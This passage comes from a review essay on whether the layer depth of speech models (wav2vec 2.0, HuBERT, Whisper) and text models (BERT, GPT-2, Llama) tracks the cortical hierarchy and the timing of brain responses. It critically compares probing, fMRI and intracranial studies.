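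The four studies agree that, roughly, deeper layers improve predictions of brain activity more outside primary auditory cortex than inside it. The gain that Evanson and colleagues found in the STG and STS fits this pattern. Only the map by Millet and colleagues suggests a longer progression, from Heschl's gyrus through the temporal lobe to the IFG.

### What successive layers contain

A match between a deep layer and a later cortical area is hard to interpret without knowing what the layer contains. Researchers investigate this with probes, linear models that predict a property of the speech from a layer's activations, without any brain data. In 2021, Pasad, Chou and Livescu probed wav2vec 2.0 this way for acoustic features, phones (individual speech sounds), words and word meaning.

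Vaidya and colleagues ran similar probes on their fMRI stories. In most of their models, the lowest layers best represented the strength of the sound in each frequency band. Lower-middle layers were best for changes in the sound over time and frequency, and upper-middle layers for word identity. Contrary to the expected order, the uppermost layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT represented phonemes best, above the layers that were best for words. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that knowing the word helps to identify its phonemes, as it does for human listeners.

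Another explanation is the training task, in which wav2vec 2.0 has to identify masked units that each come from only 25 milliseconds of sound. The middle layers benefit from collecting context, but the last layers must use that context to guess a brief piece of sound. We should therefore expect the last layers to become somewhat more like the input again, with more information about the local sound and less about words. The brain scores are consistent with this, since the deepest layers predicted cortical activity less well than the upper-middle ones.

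If so, depth is a poor measure of abstraction at the top of the network, which also affects the comparison with Llama 3.1. In wav2vec 2.0, a depth of 0.8 is about transformer layer 8 to 10, depending on whether the convolutional blocks are counted, and is probably close to the layer that best predicts brain activity. In text models, the best layer tends to lie between the two depths that Evanson and colleagues chose. Those depths may therefore have suited wav2vec 2.0 but not Llama 3.1.

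Millet and colleagues probed their own models with recordings of short English sentences. The table shows the transformer layer, out of 12, where each property was easiest to predict. The values are averages over ten splits of the data, so they are not always whole numbers.

| Model | Spectrogram | Phones | Word meaning | Sentence meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 1.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
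| Trained on French | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Trained on non-speech sounds | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Trained to transcribe English phonemes | 1.0 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The step from sound to speech is clear in all the speech-trained models, but the English model has no sequence from phones to words to sentences. The French model does have one, although it had not learned the language of the test sentences. In the model trained on non-speech sounds, the probe for word meaning peaks at layer 7, as it does in the English model. A model trained on non-speech sounds can't have learned what English words mean, so the probe must be using something correlated with meaning, such as the length or sound of the word.

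A peak therefore shows where a property is easiest to predict, not how much of it the layer contains. Millet and colleagues found that the amount of information about phones, words and sentences increased specifically with training on speech, and on the right language, whereas the amount of acoustic information did not.

Li and colleagues measured how much of HuBERT's own activity simple features could explain. At the output of the convolutional blocks, the spectrogram uniquely explained 20.0% of the variance and phonetic features 1.7%. By transformer layer 4, the spectrogram's share had fallen to 2.7% and the phonetic share had risen to 3.5%. The phonetic share peaked at only 4.0%, in layer 11. The main change is that simple acoustic information drops steeply, while phonetic information rises slightly. These shares leave out whatever the two sets of features explain jointly, but they still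 suggest that deep layers encode much more than phonemes.

Context explains part of the remainder. In HuBERT's deeper layers, attention followed the boundaries of the preceding phonemes and syllables more closely, and the layers where attention followed them most closely also predicted STG activity best. An untrained HuBERT showed no such increase with depth, so the pattern is learned. The link to the brain is less certain, because there are only 12 layers and anything else that increases with depth would also correlate with the STG scores.

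### Whether "deep" means "semantic"

If deep layers represent language and not just sound, their match with the brain should depend on the language. Li and colleagues tested this with English and Mandarin speech. In English-speaking patients, a HuBERT trained on English predicted the STG better for English speech, and this advantage grew from 0.16 at the convolutional output to 0.31 at transformer layer 10, on the same relative scale as before. In Mandarin-speaking patients, a HuBERT trained on Mandarin predicted the STG better for Mandarin speech, and the advantage grew from 0.29 to 0.41.

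In this mirror-image result, the model and the listeners changed together. A HuBERT trained on English might represent English speech in more detail and so better predict any listener's response to it, even if the listener doesn't understand English. Millet and colleagues kept the listeners fixed and changed only the model's training language, and the scores in their table differ by just 0.003 or 0.004. Even if the scores do depend on language, they need not depend on meaning, since languages also differ in their syllables and sound sequences.

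Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, tested the role of meaning more directly. They used fMRI recordings from six people who listened to and read the same stories. The speech models were wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. For comparison, they included three text models, among them BERT and GPT-2.

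Their method removes a set of low-level features from a layer and checks whether what is left still predicts the brain. If $W$ contains the layer's activations and $L$ the features, they fit a regression from $L$ to $W$ and keep the remainder:

$$W_{\text{rest}} = W - L\hat\theta$$

The low-level features included the spectrogram, the number of phonemes, pairs of neighbouring phonemes, and 108 statistics about classes of speech sounds. The later language areas were the inferior and middle frontal gyri, the angular gyrus, and the side of the temporal lobe.

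Without the low-level features, the speech models' scores in the later areas fell to chance, while the text models kept most of theirs. In early auditory cortex, the speech models still predicted a good deal of activity, but the text models predicted almost none. Giving the speech models up to 64 seconds of sound instead of two made no difference. Oota and colleagues conclude that speech models lack the semantic information that matters in the later areas, and that earlier reports of a match there mostly reflect low-level features.

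The conclusion is probably too strong for speech models in general. The main results average over all layers, which dilutes any contribution from the deepest ones. Some of the "low-level" features also contain information about words, because a sequence of phonemes largely determines the word. Removing pairs of phonemes lowered even BERT's score in the later areas by 20% to 40%, although BERT receives only text. The second objection is weaker for wav2vec 2.0. Removing just the statistics about classes of speech sounds lowered its score in those areas by 80% to 100%, and those statistics contain much less information about which words the speaker used.

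### Simple features explain most of the match, and some of them are about meaning

The most detailed answer so far comes from Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in October 2026. They analysed electrocorticography from nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. The speech models were large versions, with 24 to 48 layers, of Whisper, HuBERT and a similar model, WavLM, but did not include wav2vec 2.0.

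The researchers described the podcast with six sets of features: two acoustic sets, the presence of speech, phonemes, grammar and meaning. For meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes/no questions about each word, such as whether it described a physical action. They then calculated how much of a speech model's success these features could account for. If $M$ is a layer of the model and $F$ all six sets together, the share is

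$$\frac{R^2_M + R^2_F - R^2_{M+F}}{R^2_M}$$

It was above 95% in the earliest layers and still above 75% in the last. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that speech models match the brain mostly because they represent simple, interpretable features of speech.

The six "simple" sets include grammar and meaning, so a layer could match the brain entirely through word meaning and still have a share of 100%. The result therefore doesn't settle whether deep layers are semantic, but it does count against the idea that speech models predict the brain through a complex code that linguists have no terms for.

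Shimizu and colleagues looked at a part of the IFG where the features of meaning explained activity that none of the other five sets could. When they added a speech model, it could account for about 40% of this unique contribution. The overlap remained after they controlled for how common and how predictable each word was. It increased with layer depth, model size, and the amount of preceding sound, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and 30 seconds for Whisper. The effect of context is evidence against an overlooked acoustic feature as the explanation, because such a feature would be unlikely to need so much preceding sound.

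Shimizu and colleagues think this explains why Oota and colleagues got a negative result with intermediate layers of a small Whisper. In Shimizu and colleagues' own data, such a model shows hardly any semantic overlap. The explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to the base version of wav2vec 2.0, which has only 12 transformer layers and is much smaller than the models in which they found the most semantic overlap. Since this version was also not trained on French, it is very unlikely that its deep layer improved the predictions for the French audiobook by representing word meaning.

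Deeper layers could also add information about a longer stretch of sound. Whisper's early layers precisely captured the last 50 milliseconds of the spectrogram, while deeper layers lost this detail but reflected more of the preceding half second. The activity explained by both Whisper and the half-second spectrogram decreased with layer depth in Heschl's gyrus, but increased up to about layer 16 of 32 in the STG. This pattern fits the order of timescales in the cortex and doesn't require any information about words.

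The same data also show roughly how much a shallow layer adds to a deep one, which Evanson and colleagues did not report. Adding layer 0 to each model's best layer raised the average brain score by only 0.001 to 0.003, much less than the deep layer of wav2vec 2.0 had added to the shallow one. The comparison is rough because the models and recordings differ, but it suggests that a deep layer retains most of what a shallow layer can contribute.

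The best layer does not retain everything useful, however, since adding the six sets of features to it raised the score by 0.012 to 0.014. Layer 0 may have helped so much less partly because the researchers kept only the vector at the end of each window, which in Whisper's first layers covers very little time.

Training on brain recordings may give speech models some of the semantics they lack. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, and separately Vattikonda and colleagues, fine-tuned speech models on fMRI data. According to Shimizu and colleagues, this can improve the models' match with language areas. If the improvement is semantic, the architecture is not what prevents speech models from representing meaning. But a model trained on brain data cannot be used to show that a brain-like order emerges from speech alone.

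### From sound to text within Whisper

Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder uses the result to write a transcript one token at a time. Because the two parts are trained together, comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing separately trained models such as wav2vec 2.0 and Llama 3.1.

Kazemian, Parvizi and colleagues (2025), in *Intracranial EEG reveals multiplexed encoding of auditory, speech, and language embeddings*, recorded from 344 contacts in five people listening to half an hour of audiobook excerpts. At each moment around the start of a word, they measured how well each model predicted the activity. Whisper's encoder behaved partly like an auditory model and partly like a language model. Its decoder's time course was closer to those of GPT-2 and Llama 3.

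We would expect this if Whisper gradually turned sound into language in a way that resembles the brain. The evidence is preliminary, though, because the short conference paper describes the difference between encoder and decoder from plots of the scores, without a statistical test. The decoder also receives the preceding words of the transcript, so it might resemble a text model simply because its input includes text.

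The spatial result fits a hierarchy less well. Kazemian and colleagues combined Llama 3 with a network from Tuckute and colleagues that was trained to recognise words from sound. Each model explained activity that the other could not, but both did best at electrode contacts in the temporal lobe. At the scale of a single contact, the two models' features overlap in the same stretch of cortex.

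## Text models and the order of language areas

The clearest order in speech models depends on the step from sound to speech. Text models don't include this step, so they can show an order only among the later language areas. Several groups found that deeper layers predict later areas within this set, but a 2026 study in three languages found almost no such order.

### Word information before the first layer

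The embedding table of a text model gives every token its own vector, so a linear classifier can tell tokens apart before the first layer runs. The vectors also hold some information about meaning, because training adjusts them along with the rest of the model and tends to give similar vectors to tokens that people use in similar ways.

The table lacks context. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the phrase "hatch the secret plan", where only a later layer can add information from "hatch" to the vector for "plan".

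Recent probes suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from its vector after the early layers, even though each layer adds to the vector without erasing it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes trained to recover the input token from its vector at each layer. They worked best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle half of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports similar probes of 25 language models in six languages. Word identity was again prominent in early layers and harder for a linear classifier to read in later ones. Inflection (the grammatical form of a word, such as singular or plural) remained linearly readable in every layer.

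Encoding models are also linear, so a word's identity is most available to them near the input. This supports Evanson and colleagues' suggestion that a shallow layer of Llama 3.1 already represents words. Layers may still differ in how they represent meaning, which is distinct from a token's identity. For example, "sofa" and "couch" are different tokens with almost the same meaning, and a middle layer could blur the difference in form while keeping the shared meaning.

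### What context adds to single words

If layer 0 represents single words and deeper layers add context, the simplest test is to compare the two. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, did this with 102 Dutch speakers, who read sentences of 9 to 15 words in an fMRI scanner and again during MEG. The words appeared on a screen one at a time, and the sentences did not form a story. The researchers trained their own text models on Dutch Wikipedia and compared layer 0 with layer 9 of a 12-layer model:

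$$\Delta R = R(\text{layer 9}) - R(\text{layer 0})$$

This measure resembles the layer gain that Evanson and colleagues used, but it subtracts the scores of two separate encoding models instead of combining both layers in one model. It can therefore be zero even if layer 9 contains information that layer 0 lacks, as long as layer 0 makes up for it in some other way.

In the fMRI data, layer 9 scored higher than layer 0 by 0.016 in the inferior frontal cortex, 0.012 in the superior temporal gyrus (STG) and 0.010 in the angular gyrus. The difference was also significant in many other areas of both hemispheres. Context therefore raised scores throughout the language areas, and somewhat more in the frontal lobe than in the STG.

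That fits a hierarchy only loosely. Layer 0 already scored 0.052 in the left STG and 0.053 in the inferior temporal cortex and middle frontal gyrus, so information about single words was not confined to early language areas. Two layers are also too few to tell whether the best layer gets steadily deeper from one area to the next, though they do show that a deeper layer can improve on one with no context at all. The comparison that found no gain for Llama 3.1 started at about layer 3, where attention has already mixed in earlier words.

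Kumar and colleagues tested every layer of BERT, a 12-layer text model that uses the words on both sides of each word. They used fMRI recordings from 63 people listening to stories and gave the model the words from the current scan and the 20 before it. In most of the ten brain regions they examined, from Heschl's gyrus to the prefrontal cortex, scores rose with depth and peaked in a late-middle or final layer. The researchers concluded that the order of the layers "does not cleanly map onto a cortical hierarchy".

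Kumar and colleagues did find an order in what the attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer, contribute at each layer. They call these contributions transformations and extracted them separately because a layer's activations also contain everything accumulated from earlier layers. On a map of the best layer for each piece of cortex, the transformations showed a progression from shallower to deeper layers, whereas for the accumulated activations the last layers scored best in most areas. Scores also changed about twice as much from one layer to the next for the transformations as for the activations.

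This makes sense if the accumulated activations hide differences between layers. The activations at layer 8 can predict an area because of something that layer 3 added, but the transformation at layer 8 is mostly new. A hierarchy could therefore exist in the model's operations and be nearly undetectable in the activations that most other studies use.

An analysis of BERT's 144 attention heads makes layer depth seem less important, however. Kumar and colleagues measured how heavily the encoding model relied on each head in each piece of cortex, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first two components explained 92% of the variation, and the second correlated at 0.65 with how far back in the text a head attends. The heads that attended furthest back were most important in prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas. Layer depth correlated best with the ninth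 component, at 0.45, but the first nine components together explained 95% of the variation, so the ninth can account for only about half a percent.

Depth correlated at just 0.26 with the first component. The visible gradient had middle layers at one end and both early and late layers at the other, so it didn't progress from shallow to deep. The match between heads and the cortex therefore seems to follow how far back a head attends more closely than it follows the head's layer. This fits the order of timescales that Lerner and colleagues found with scrambled stories, and it doesn't require deep layers to match late areas. GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, gave similar results, though depth was more prominent, correlating at 0.60 with the third component.

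### Better models and larger models

If text models become more brain-like as they improve, an order that is faint in BERT might be clearer in a stronger model. In *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain*, Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024) compared 12 language models with intracranial recordings. The models had roughly the same number of parameters, so size could not explain the differences between them. As Samuel Nastase notes in *Open reviews* (2024), the models with higher scores on comprehension and reasoning tests tended to predict brain activity better. They also had a more brain-like order of layers, which the researchers measured by relating each layer's match to distance along the cortex from sensory areas.

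This measures spatial order directly and uses all the layers. But ranking areas by their distance from sensory cortex puts them all on a single line, which suits a simple hierarchy better than two streams. Twelve models are also a small sample, and models that do better on tests may differ in other ways, such as the amount and quality of their training text. We can't determine from the correlation which difference matters.

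Better models also do not always resemble the brain more. In 2021, Nonaka and colleagues found that better vision networks could have a less brain-like order of layers. Caucheteux and King found that brain scores rose as their text models got better at predicting words, but the best models scored slightly lower than some weaker ones.

Lei and colleagues also compared model quality with brain scores, using their 14 models and the Mandarin recordings of *The Little Prince*. They estimated one brain response for each of the story's 1,577 sentences and used each model layer to predict it in six language regions per hemisphere. Among the 13 models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, those that did better on a translation test tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.601, p = 0.030).

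The translation test is a doubtful measure of quality. A model passed an item if its vector for a Chinese sentence was closer to the correct English translation than to four altered versions, so random guessing would pass 20% of the time. The best model, instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, scored 31.4, and two models scored below 8. One altered version scrambled the word order and another used synonyms, so a model that understands both languages well could still fail if its sentence vectors are insensitive to such changes.

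Lei and colleagues conclude that better performance drives models toward "brain-like hierarchies", but they did not test whether the best layer gets deeper from one language region to the next. Their study therefore supports a link between the translation test and prediction but provides little evidence about the order of language regions.

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a spatial order. Ten epilepsy patients listened to a half-hour podcast of about 5,000 words while electrodes on the surface of the cortex recorded their brain activity. The researchers selected 160 left-hemisphere electrodes from eight patients, using an older type of word vector to avoid favouring any of the models being compared. They then tested models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Much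 of the analysis covered four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 20 billion parameters and were trained on the same collection of text.

For each electrode, Hong and colleagues found the layer with the highest score at any moment within two seconds of a word's onset. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, electrodes in the STG matched earlier layers than electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG) did. A similar trend appeared in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and partly in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. It was absent in the largest model, where most electrodes best matched a layer in the first quarter of the network.

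The order reappeared in the largest model when the researchers kept only the electrodes whose best layer was in the first half of the model's layers. The table gives the average best layer as a percentage of the model's depth. The electrode counts are from before this selection.

| Area | Electrodes | Average best layer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle STG | 28 | 21.9% | 10.6 |
| Anterior STG | 13 | 29.7% | 18.0 |
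| Middle part of the IFG (Brodmann area 45) | 26 | 30.2% | 16.0 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 31.1% | 16.3 |
| Rear part of the IFG (Brodmann area 44) | 19 | 37.0% | 13.1 |

The model has 44 layers, so the average rises from about layer 10 in the middle STG to about layer 16 in the rear IFG. If most electrodes passed the selection and we treat them as independent, this difference is about four times its standard error. The averages for the anterior STG, the middle IFG and the temporal pole are within 1.5 percentage points of one another, too close to rank. The data therefore support at most two or three steps in the order of areas.

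The selection of electrodes could also make the order look cleaner than it is. If some electrodes in the middle STG matched layer 40 best, dropping them would lower that area's average. And because the electrodes come from eight patients with different coverage, differences between areas could partly reflect differences between patients.

Hong and colleagues' results also show why comparing models by fractional depth can mislead. Scores in the smallest model peaked about three quarters of the way up, around layer 9 of 12. In the largest, most electrodes peaked by about layer 11 of 44. The number of layers before the peak is similar, but because the models differ so much in total depth, a fractional depth of 0.8 is near the peak in the smallest model and far beyond it in the largest.

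Larger models predicted brain activity better, up to about 7 billion parameters, but smaller ones showed a clearer spatial order. A model that predicts brain activity well therefore doesn't necessarily have layers that follow the brain's order. These results don't contradict those of Mischler and colleagues, who compared models of equal size.

### Little order in three languages

Yang and colleagues tested whether the order holds across languages. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who each heard *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. The main model was a multilingual version of BERT. They also tested a separate BERT for each language and, for English, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral.

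The models predicted activity in much the same areas in all three languages, including the STG, the IFG and the inferior parietal lobule. Depth made little difference, and in the multilingual model most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most of the 416 brain regions. In the Mandarin recordings, however, layers 5–6 differed from layers 10–12 in a small set of regions.

GPT-2's layers differed even less. Of its 66 pairs of layers, 61 did not differ in any region, and the other five each differed in just one. Mistral's 32 layers make 496 pairs, of which 75.4% did not differ in any region. Layers 1 and 14 differed most, in 58 regions. Layer 14 is near the middle of the network, so this doesn't suggest that the deepest layers have a special role. Neither model showed a simple progression from early to late areas.

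The maps of best layers were also inconsistent across languages. Early layers predicted best in the posterior STG for Mandarin, in frontal areas for English and in the occipital cortex for French. The Mandarin result fits a hierarchy, but the English result is the opposite of what a hierarchy would predict. The French result may mean nothing, because the occipital cortex mainly handles vision.

Yang and colleagues also report correlations of only 0.001 to 0.022 between languages. These correlations compare how consistently the same layer came out best for each region when the researchers resampled the participants, not which layer it was. The near-zero values mean that a region with a stable best layer in one language was no more likely to have a stable one in another. The evidence that the best layers themselves differ between languages comes from comparing the maps by eye.

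The researchers argue that noise can't explain the disagreement, because the best layer in the resampled data matched the original in about 90% of regions within each language. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because resampling draws from the same participants. The original best layer will usually still win most often, even if it wins in only a quarter of the resamples. Splitting speakers of one language into two groups and comparing their maps would be a better test. If two groups of English speakers disagreed as much as English and French speakers do, the maps would be too noisy to show an order even if there was one.

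In a more convincing check, the activations of the multilingual BERT became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew, so the flat scores don't come from comparing near-identical layers. The differences between layers make little difference to how well the activations predict the brain.

#### How much context helped

Yang and colleagues also tested context more directly. In the English data, FastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector, had an average brain score of 0.0197. Layer 0 of the multilingual BERT scored 0.0157, and layer 12 scored 0.0141. (The paper's discussion says that layer 12 did better than layer 0, but the supplementary numbers point slightly the other way.)

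When the researchers put layers 0 and 12 into one model, with a separate penalty for each, layer 12 still explained unique variance in 46 regions, while layer 0 explained none. This suggests that a text model's deep layer can improve prediction over a shallow layer that contains no context. It isn't evidence that the layers follow the order of language areas, because the 46 regions were not centred on the areas that should depend most on context.

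Yang and colleagues suggest that information about word meaning persists across layers and accounts for much of the match with brain activity. The success of FastText supports this. Probes of token identity complicate it a little, since a word's surface form is harder to decode from the middle layers of a network. The information that stays equally useful for predicting brain activity is probably closer to meaning or grammar than to token identity.

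#### How far the null result goes

Several limits of the study could hide an order. The models received only the current sentence as context for each word, and sentences averaged 15 words. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, a word halfway through such a sentence has about seven words before it. That covers the windows of one to six words that Regev and colleagues found inside the language network, but some areas beyond it seem to need paragraphs, and the study did not test deep layers with that much context.

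The researchers also averaged the activity within each of 400 cortical regions and 16 regions below the cortex. If neighbouring patches match different layers, as the mosaic view of the cortex predicts, averaging would hide those differences. *The Little Prince* also has simple sentences and a mostly linear plot, and Yang and colleagues suggest that for such a story, information about single words may already explain much of the predictable activity, leaving less for context to add.

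Low scores are perhaps the most serious problem. Layer 12 averaged 0.014 across regions in English, so a layer that was 10% better would gain only 0.0014. Differences of that size are hard to detect in individual regions with a few dozen listeners, and the choice of method can easily have a larger effect. When the researchers replaced the standard haemodynamic curve with five delayed copies of the features, layer 12's average score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0076, a drop four times as large as the difference between layers 0 and 12.

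The study is therefore good evidence against a strong order that would be obvious in any language, but much weaker evidence against a small one. The null results were consistent across several models, so an unusual choice of model is less likely to explain them.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Context | Recordings | Statistic | Order across areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucheteux and King | 12-layer Dutch model | Up to three earlier sentences | fMRI and MEG, reading | Score of layer 9 minus layer 0 | Slightly larger difference in frontal areas than in the STG |
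| Kumar and colleagues | BERT, with GPT-2 as a check | 21 scans of speech | fMRI, stories | Best layer | No for activations, yes for transformations |
| Mischler and colleagues | 12 models of similar size | Varied | Intracranial | Layer match by distance from sensory areas | Yes, more so in better models |
| Lei and colleagues | 14 models, including Llama 3.1 | Current sentence | fMRI, one story | Score of each layer | Not tested |
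| Hong and colleagues | GPT-Neo, four sizes | Up to 2,048 tokens | Intracranial, podcast | Best layer | Yes in small models, only for selected electrodes in the largest |
| Yang and colleagues | Multilingual BERT, GPT-2, Mistral | Current sentence | fMRI, one story in three languages | Pairwise differences and best layer | No |

The choice of model is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ. Hong and colleagues found an order with the smallest GPT-Neo model, and Yang and colleagues found none with GPT-2. Both models are left-to-right and have 12 layers of the same width.

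The choice of statistic can explain why one group describes large differences and another describes none, because a map of best layers can look orderly even when most pairwise tests show no difference. But Yang and colleagues also mapped the best layers and saw no common order, so the statistic does not explain why the maps look different.

Context length is a better candidate explanation, since Hong and colleagues gave their models far more text. Raugel and colleagues found that longer contexts sharpened the match between layer depth and the timing of brain activity, and they could also sharpen the match with the order of language areas. But Kumar and colleagues also used contexts much longer than a sentence, and BERT's activations still showed no clean order. Caucheteux and King saw no qualitative change when they varied context length, although their sentences were unrelated, so earlier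 ones provided little useful context.

The results differ mainly by type of recording. The two intracranial studies found an order in the layers' activations, while the two fMRI studies that looked for one in every layer did not. Electrodes record from a much smaller area than Yang and colleagues' regions, and Hong and colleagues kept only the electrodes that responded to words. They could also score each layer at the moment it best matched brain activity, whereas fMRI blends the responses to several words. Goldstein and colleagues report that deeper layers match later brain activity, a sequence that this blending would largely hide.

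The apparent order in intracranial studies could also come from a few patients, because different patients contribute unequally to the areas being compared, whereas an fMRI study covers the same areas in every listener. If the order comes from better recordings instead, it should also appear within single patients who have electrodes in both the STG and the IFG.

How a study handles sound may also matter. Kumar and colleagues included phonemes and word rate in their regressions to account for brain activity that only follows the speech. Yang and colleagues used only the network's activations, and their text model scored highest in primary auditory cortex even though it had received no sound. Every layer's vectors appear at the same word onsets, so all layers can follow the pace of the speech equally well. This would raise all their scores and make differences between layers harder to see.

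The fairest test would change one thing at a time. For instance, researchers could test GPT-2 on the existing *Little Prince* recordings, first with a sentence of context and then with a thousand words. If an order appeared only with the longer context, context length would explain much of the disagreement.

### A peak in the middle

In most of these studies, intermediate layers predict brain activity better than the final ones, which is a problem for the idea that deeper layers correspond to higher cortical areas. In Caucheteux and King's models, layers between half and three quarters of the way up scored 0.011 higher than the output layers at predicting fMRI activity, and the input layers did worse still. He and Toyoizumi (2023), in *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing*, tested four layers of a small 12-layer model on fMRI recordings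 of people listening to stories. The average score rose from 0.027 at layer 1 to 0.035 at layer 5 and 0.043 at layer 9, then fell to 0.040 at layer 12.

If layer depth followed the cortical hierarchy to the top, early layers would best match early areas, middle layers would best match intermediate areas, and the last layers would best match the latest areas. Instead, He and Toyoizumi describe middle-to-late layers as the best match for both low and high areas. In Hong and colleagues' largest model, most electrodes matched layers in the first quarter best, and few matched the remaining 30 or so layers best.

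Averaging over the brain could hide some of this order. If half the areas peaked at layer 3 and half at layer 9, the average might peak at layer 6, which matches neither half best. But averaging can't explain why the last layers score lower, because scores in individual areas also tend to peak before the end. BERT in Kumar and colleagues' study comes closest to an exception, since its scores kept rising into the last layers in some regions. However, the final layers were then the best match almost everywhere, which doesn't support a spatial order either.

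He and Toyoizumi looked for the order inside a single layer instead. They reduced the activity of layer 9 to 20 components and added random noise to layer 4 to see which components it affected. They then predicted brain activity separately from the ten components layer 4 influenced most broadly and the ten it influenced least broadly. The difference between the two maps resembled a map of how slowly activity changes in each area. The broadly influenced components predicted activity relatively better in slower, higher areas.

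This is an interesting alternative, since one layer could contain information that suits several levels of the cortex. But the measure counts large responses to the noise without adjusting for how much each component normally varies. Components that vary a lot may look broadly influenced just because all their responses are large. The split could then separate components by how much they vary rather than by how complex their information is.

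The order of layers could also match the cortex only up to a turning point where, according to Cheng and colleagues, a text model switches to predicting the next token. Hong and colleagues favour that account, and a partial match would explain why they found an order in the first half of their largest model. A partial match is a weaker claim than a match between whole hierarchies, and it is harder to test fairly if researchers choose the turning point after seeing the brain scores. They could instead choose it from the text model alone, for example at the layer where the token is hardest to read, and then test whether the best layer before that point gets deeper from the STG to the IFG.

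## Layer depth and the timing of brain responses

Among the language areas, the depth of a text model's layers only weakly predicts where a match occurs, but it might still predict when. A deeper layer could match a later moment in the response to a word, even if every area goes through the same sequence. After fMRI studies had found that middle layers fit best in many language areas, *The Temporal Structure of Language Processing in the Human Brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2023) tested for such an order in time with intracranial electrodes.

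### A sequence within single areas

The final version of the study, which Goldstein and colleagues published in November 2025, used electrocorticography recordings from nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers measured high-gamma power, the strength of activity between 70 and 200 Hz, which tends to follow how often nearby neurons fire. For each electrode, they fitted a separate encoding model for each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at each of 161 time points, from two seconds before a word's onset to two seconds after it. They then averaged the scores over the electrodes in an area and noted when each layer's score peaked.

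The main analysis covers the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL ranked as the most likely next word. A second covers 1,808 words outside its top five predictions. The table gives the lag-layer correlation, which is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its peak.

| Area | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle STG | 28 | No clear order | -0.10 |
| Anterior STG | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
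| IFG | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

For predicted words, shallow layers matched earlier activity and deep layers later activity everywhere except in the middle superior temporal gyrus (STG), the area closest to primary auditory cortex. Llama 2 gave similar results, but on the same recordings, so this shows that the order isn't peculiar to GPT-2 XL, not that it would appear in other listeners. (An *Author Correction* by Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2026) fixed the colours in one figure and changed no results.)

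The result for the temporal pole comes from only six electrodes. A further analysis found that the effect of depth on timing held across electrodes and patients, but it estimated one effect for all four areas together, so it can't confirm the temporal pole result separately.

Correlations this high are consistent with a smooth progression through the layers, but can also arise without one. If the first 24 layers all peaked at one moment and the last 24 all peaked at a later one, the correlation would be 0.87, slightly above the value for the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG). Goldstein and colleagues found groups of layers that peaked together. In the two parts of the IFG they compared, the standard deviations of peak times across layers were 95 and 72 milliseconds. Evenly spaced peaks with those standard deviations would span about 330 and 250 milliseconds, or 7 and 5 milliseconds per layer.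 The analysis moved in steps of 25 milliseconds and averaged 200 milliseconds of signal at each step, so it could separate shallow from deep layers but not one layer from the next.

### Two words instead of two stages

The way the researchers extracted the vectors suggests a simpler explanation. To avoid giving the model a word before the listener had heard it, they took each word's vector from the position of the previous word. A shallow layer at that position mostly represents the previous word, while the last layer represents the model's prediction of the current word, and in the main analysis that prediction is always correct. Since the listener hears the previous word first, shallow layers would match earlier activity even if the brain simply responded to each word in turn.

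The peak times fit this explanation fairly well. In the temporal pole, layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the current word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. The podcast averages one word every 360 milliseconds, so layer 1 peaked about 260 milliseconds after the start of the previous word. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, analysed the same podcast with a smaller GPT-2, using vectors that included the current word, and found that prediction peaked about 300 milliseconds after word onset. Both peaks are therefore close to when one would expect responses to the previous and current words. But they are 500 milliseconds apart, which is longer than the average time between words, so two successive responses may not explain the whole gap.

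Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by building artificial layers that blend the first and last real ones:

$$\tilde h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h^{(1)} + \alpha\,h^{(48)}$$

They drew 46 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, sorted them, and put the resulting pseudo-layers between the real first and last layers. They repeated this 10,000 times. The lag-layer correlation was significantly higher for the real layers than for the pseudo-layers (p < 0.01). Pseudo-layers also change smoothly with depth, so smoothness alone can't explain the difference.

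The control rules out a linear blend of the two words but not an uneven one, such as one where the previous word fades over the first half of the network and the guess forms mainly in the second half. A stricter control would be to remove the layer 0 vectors of both words from every layer and check whether the order remains.

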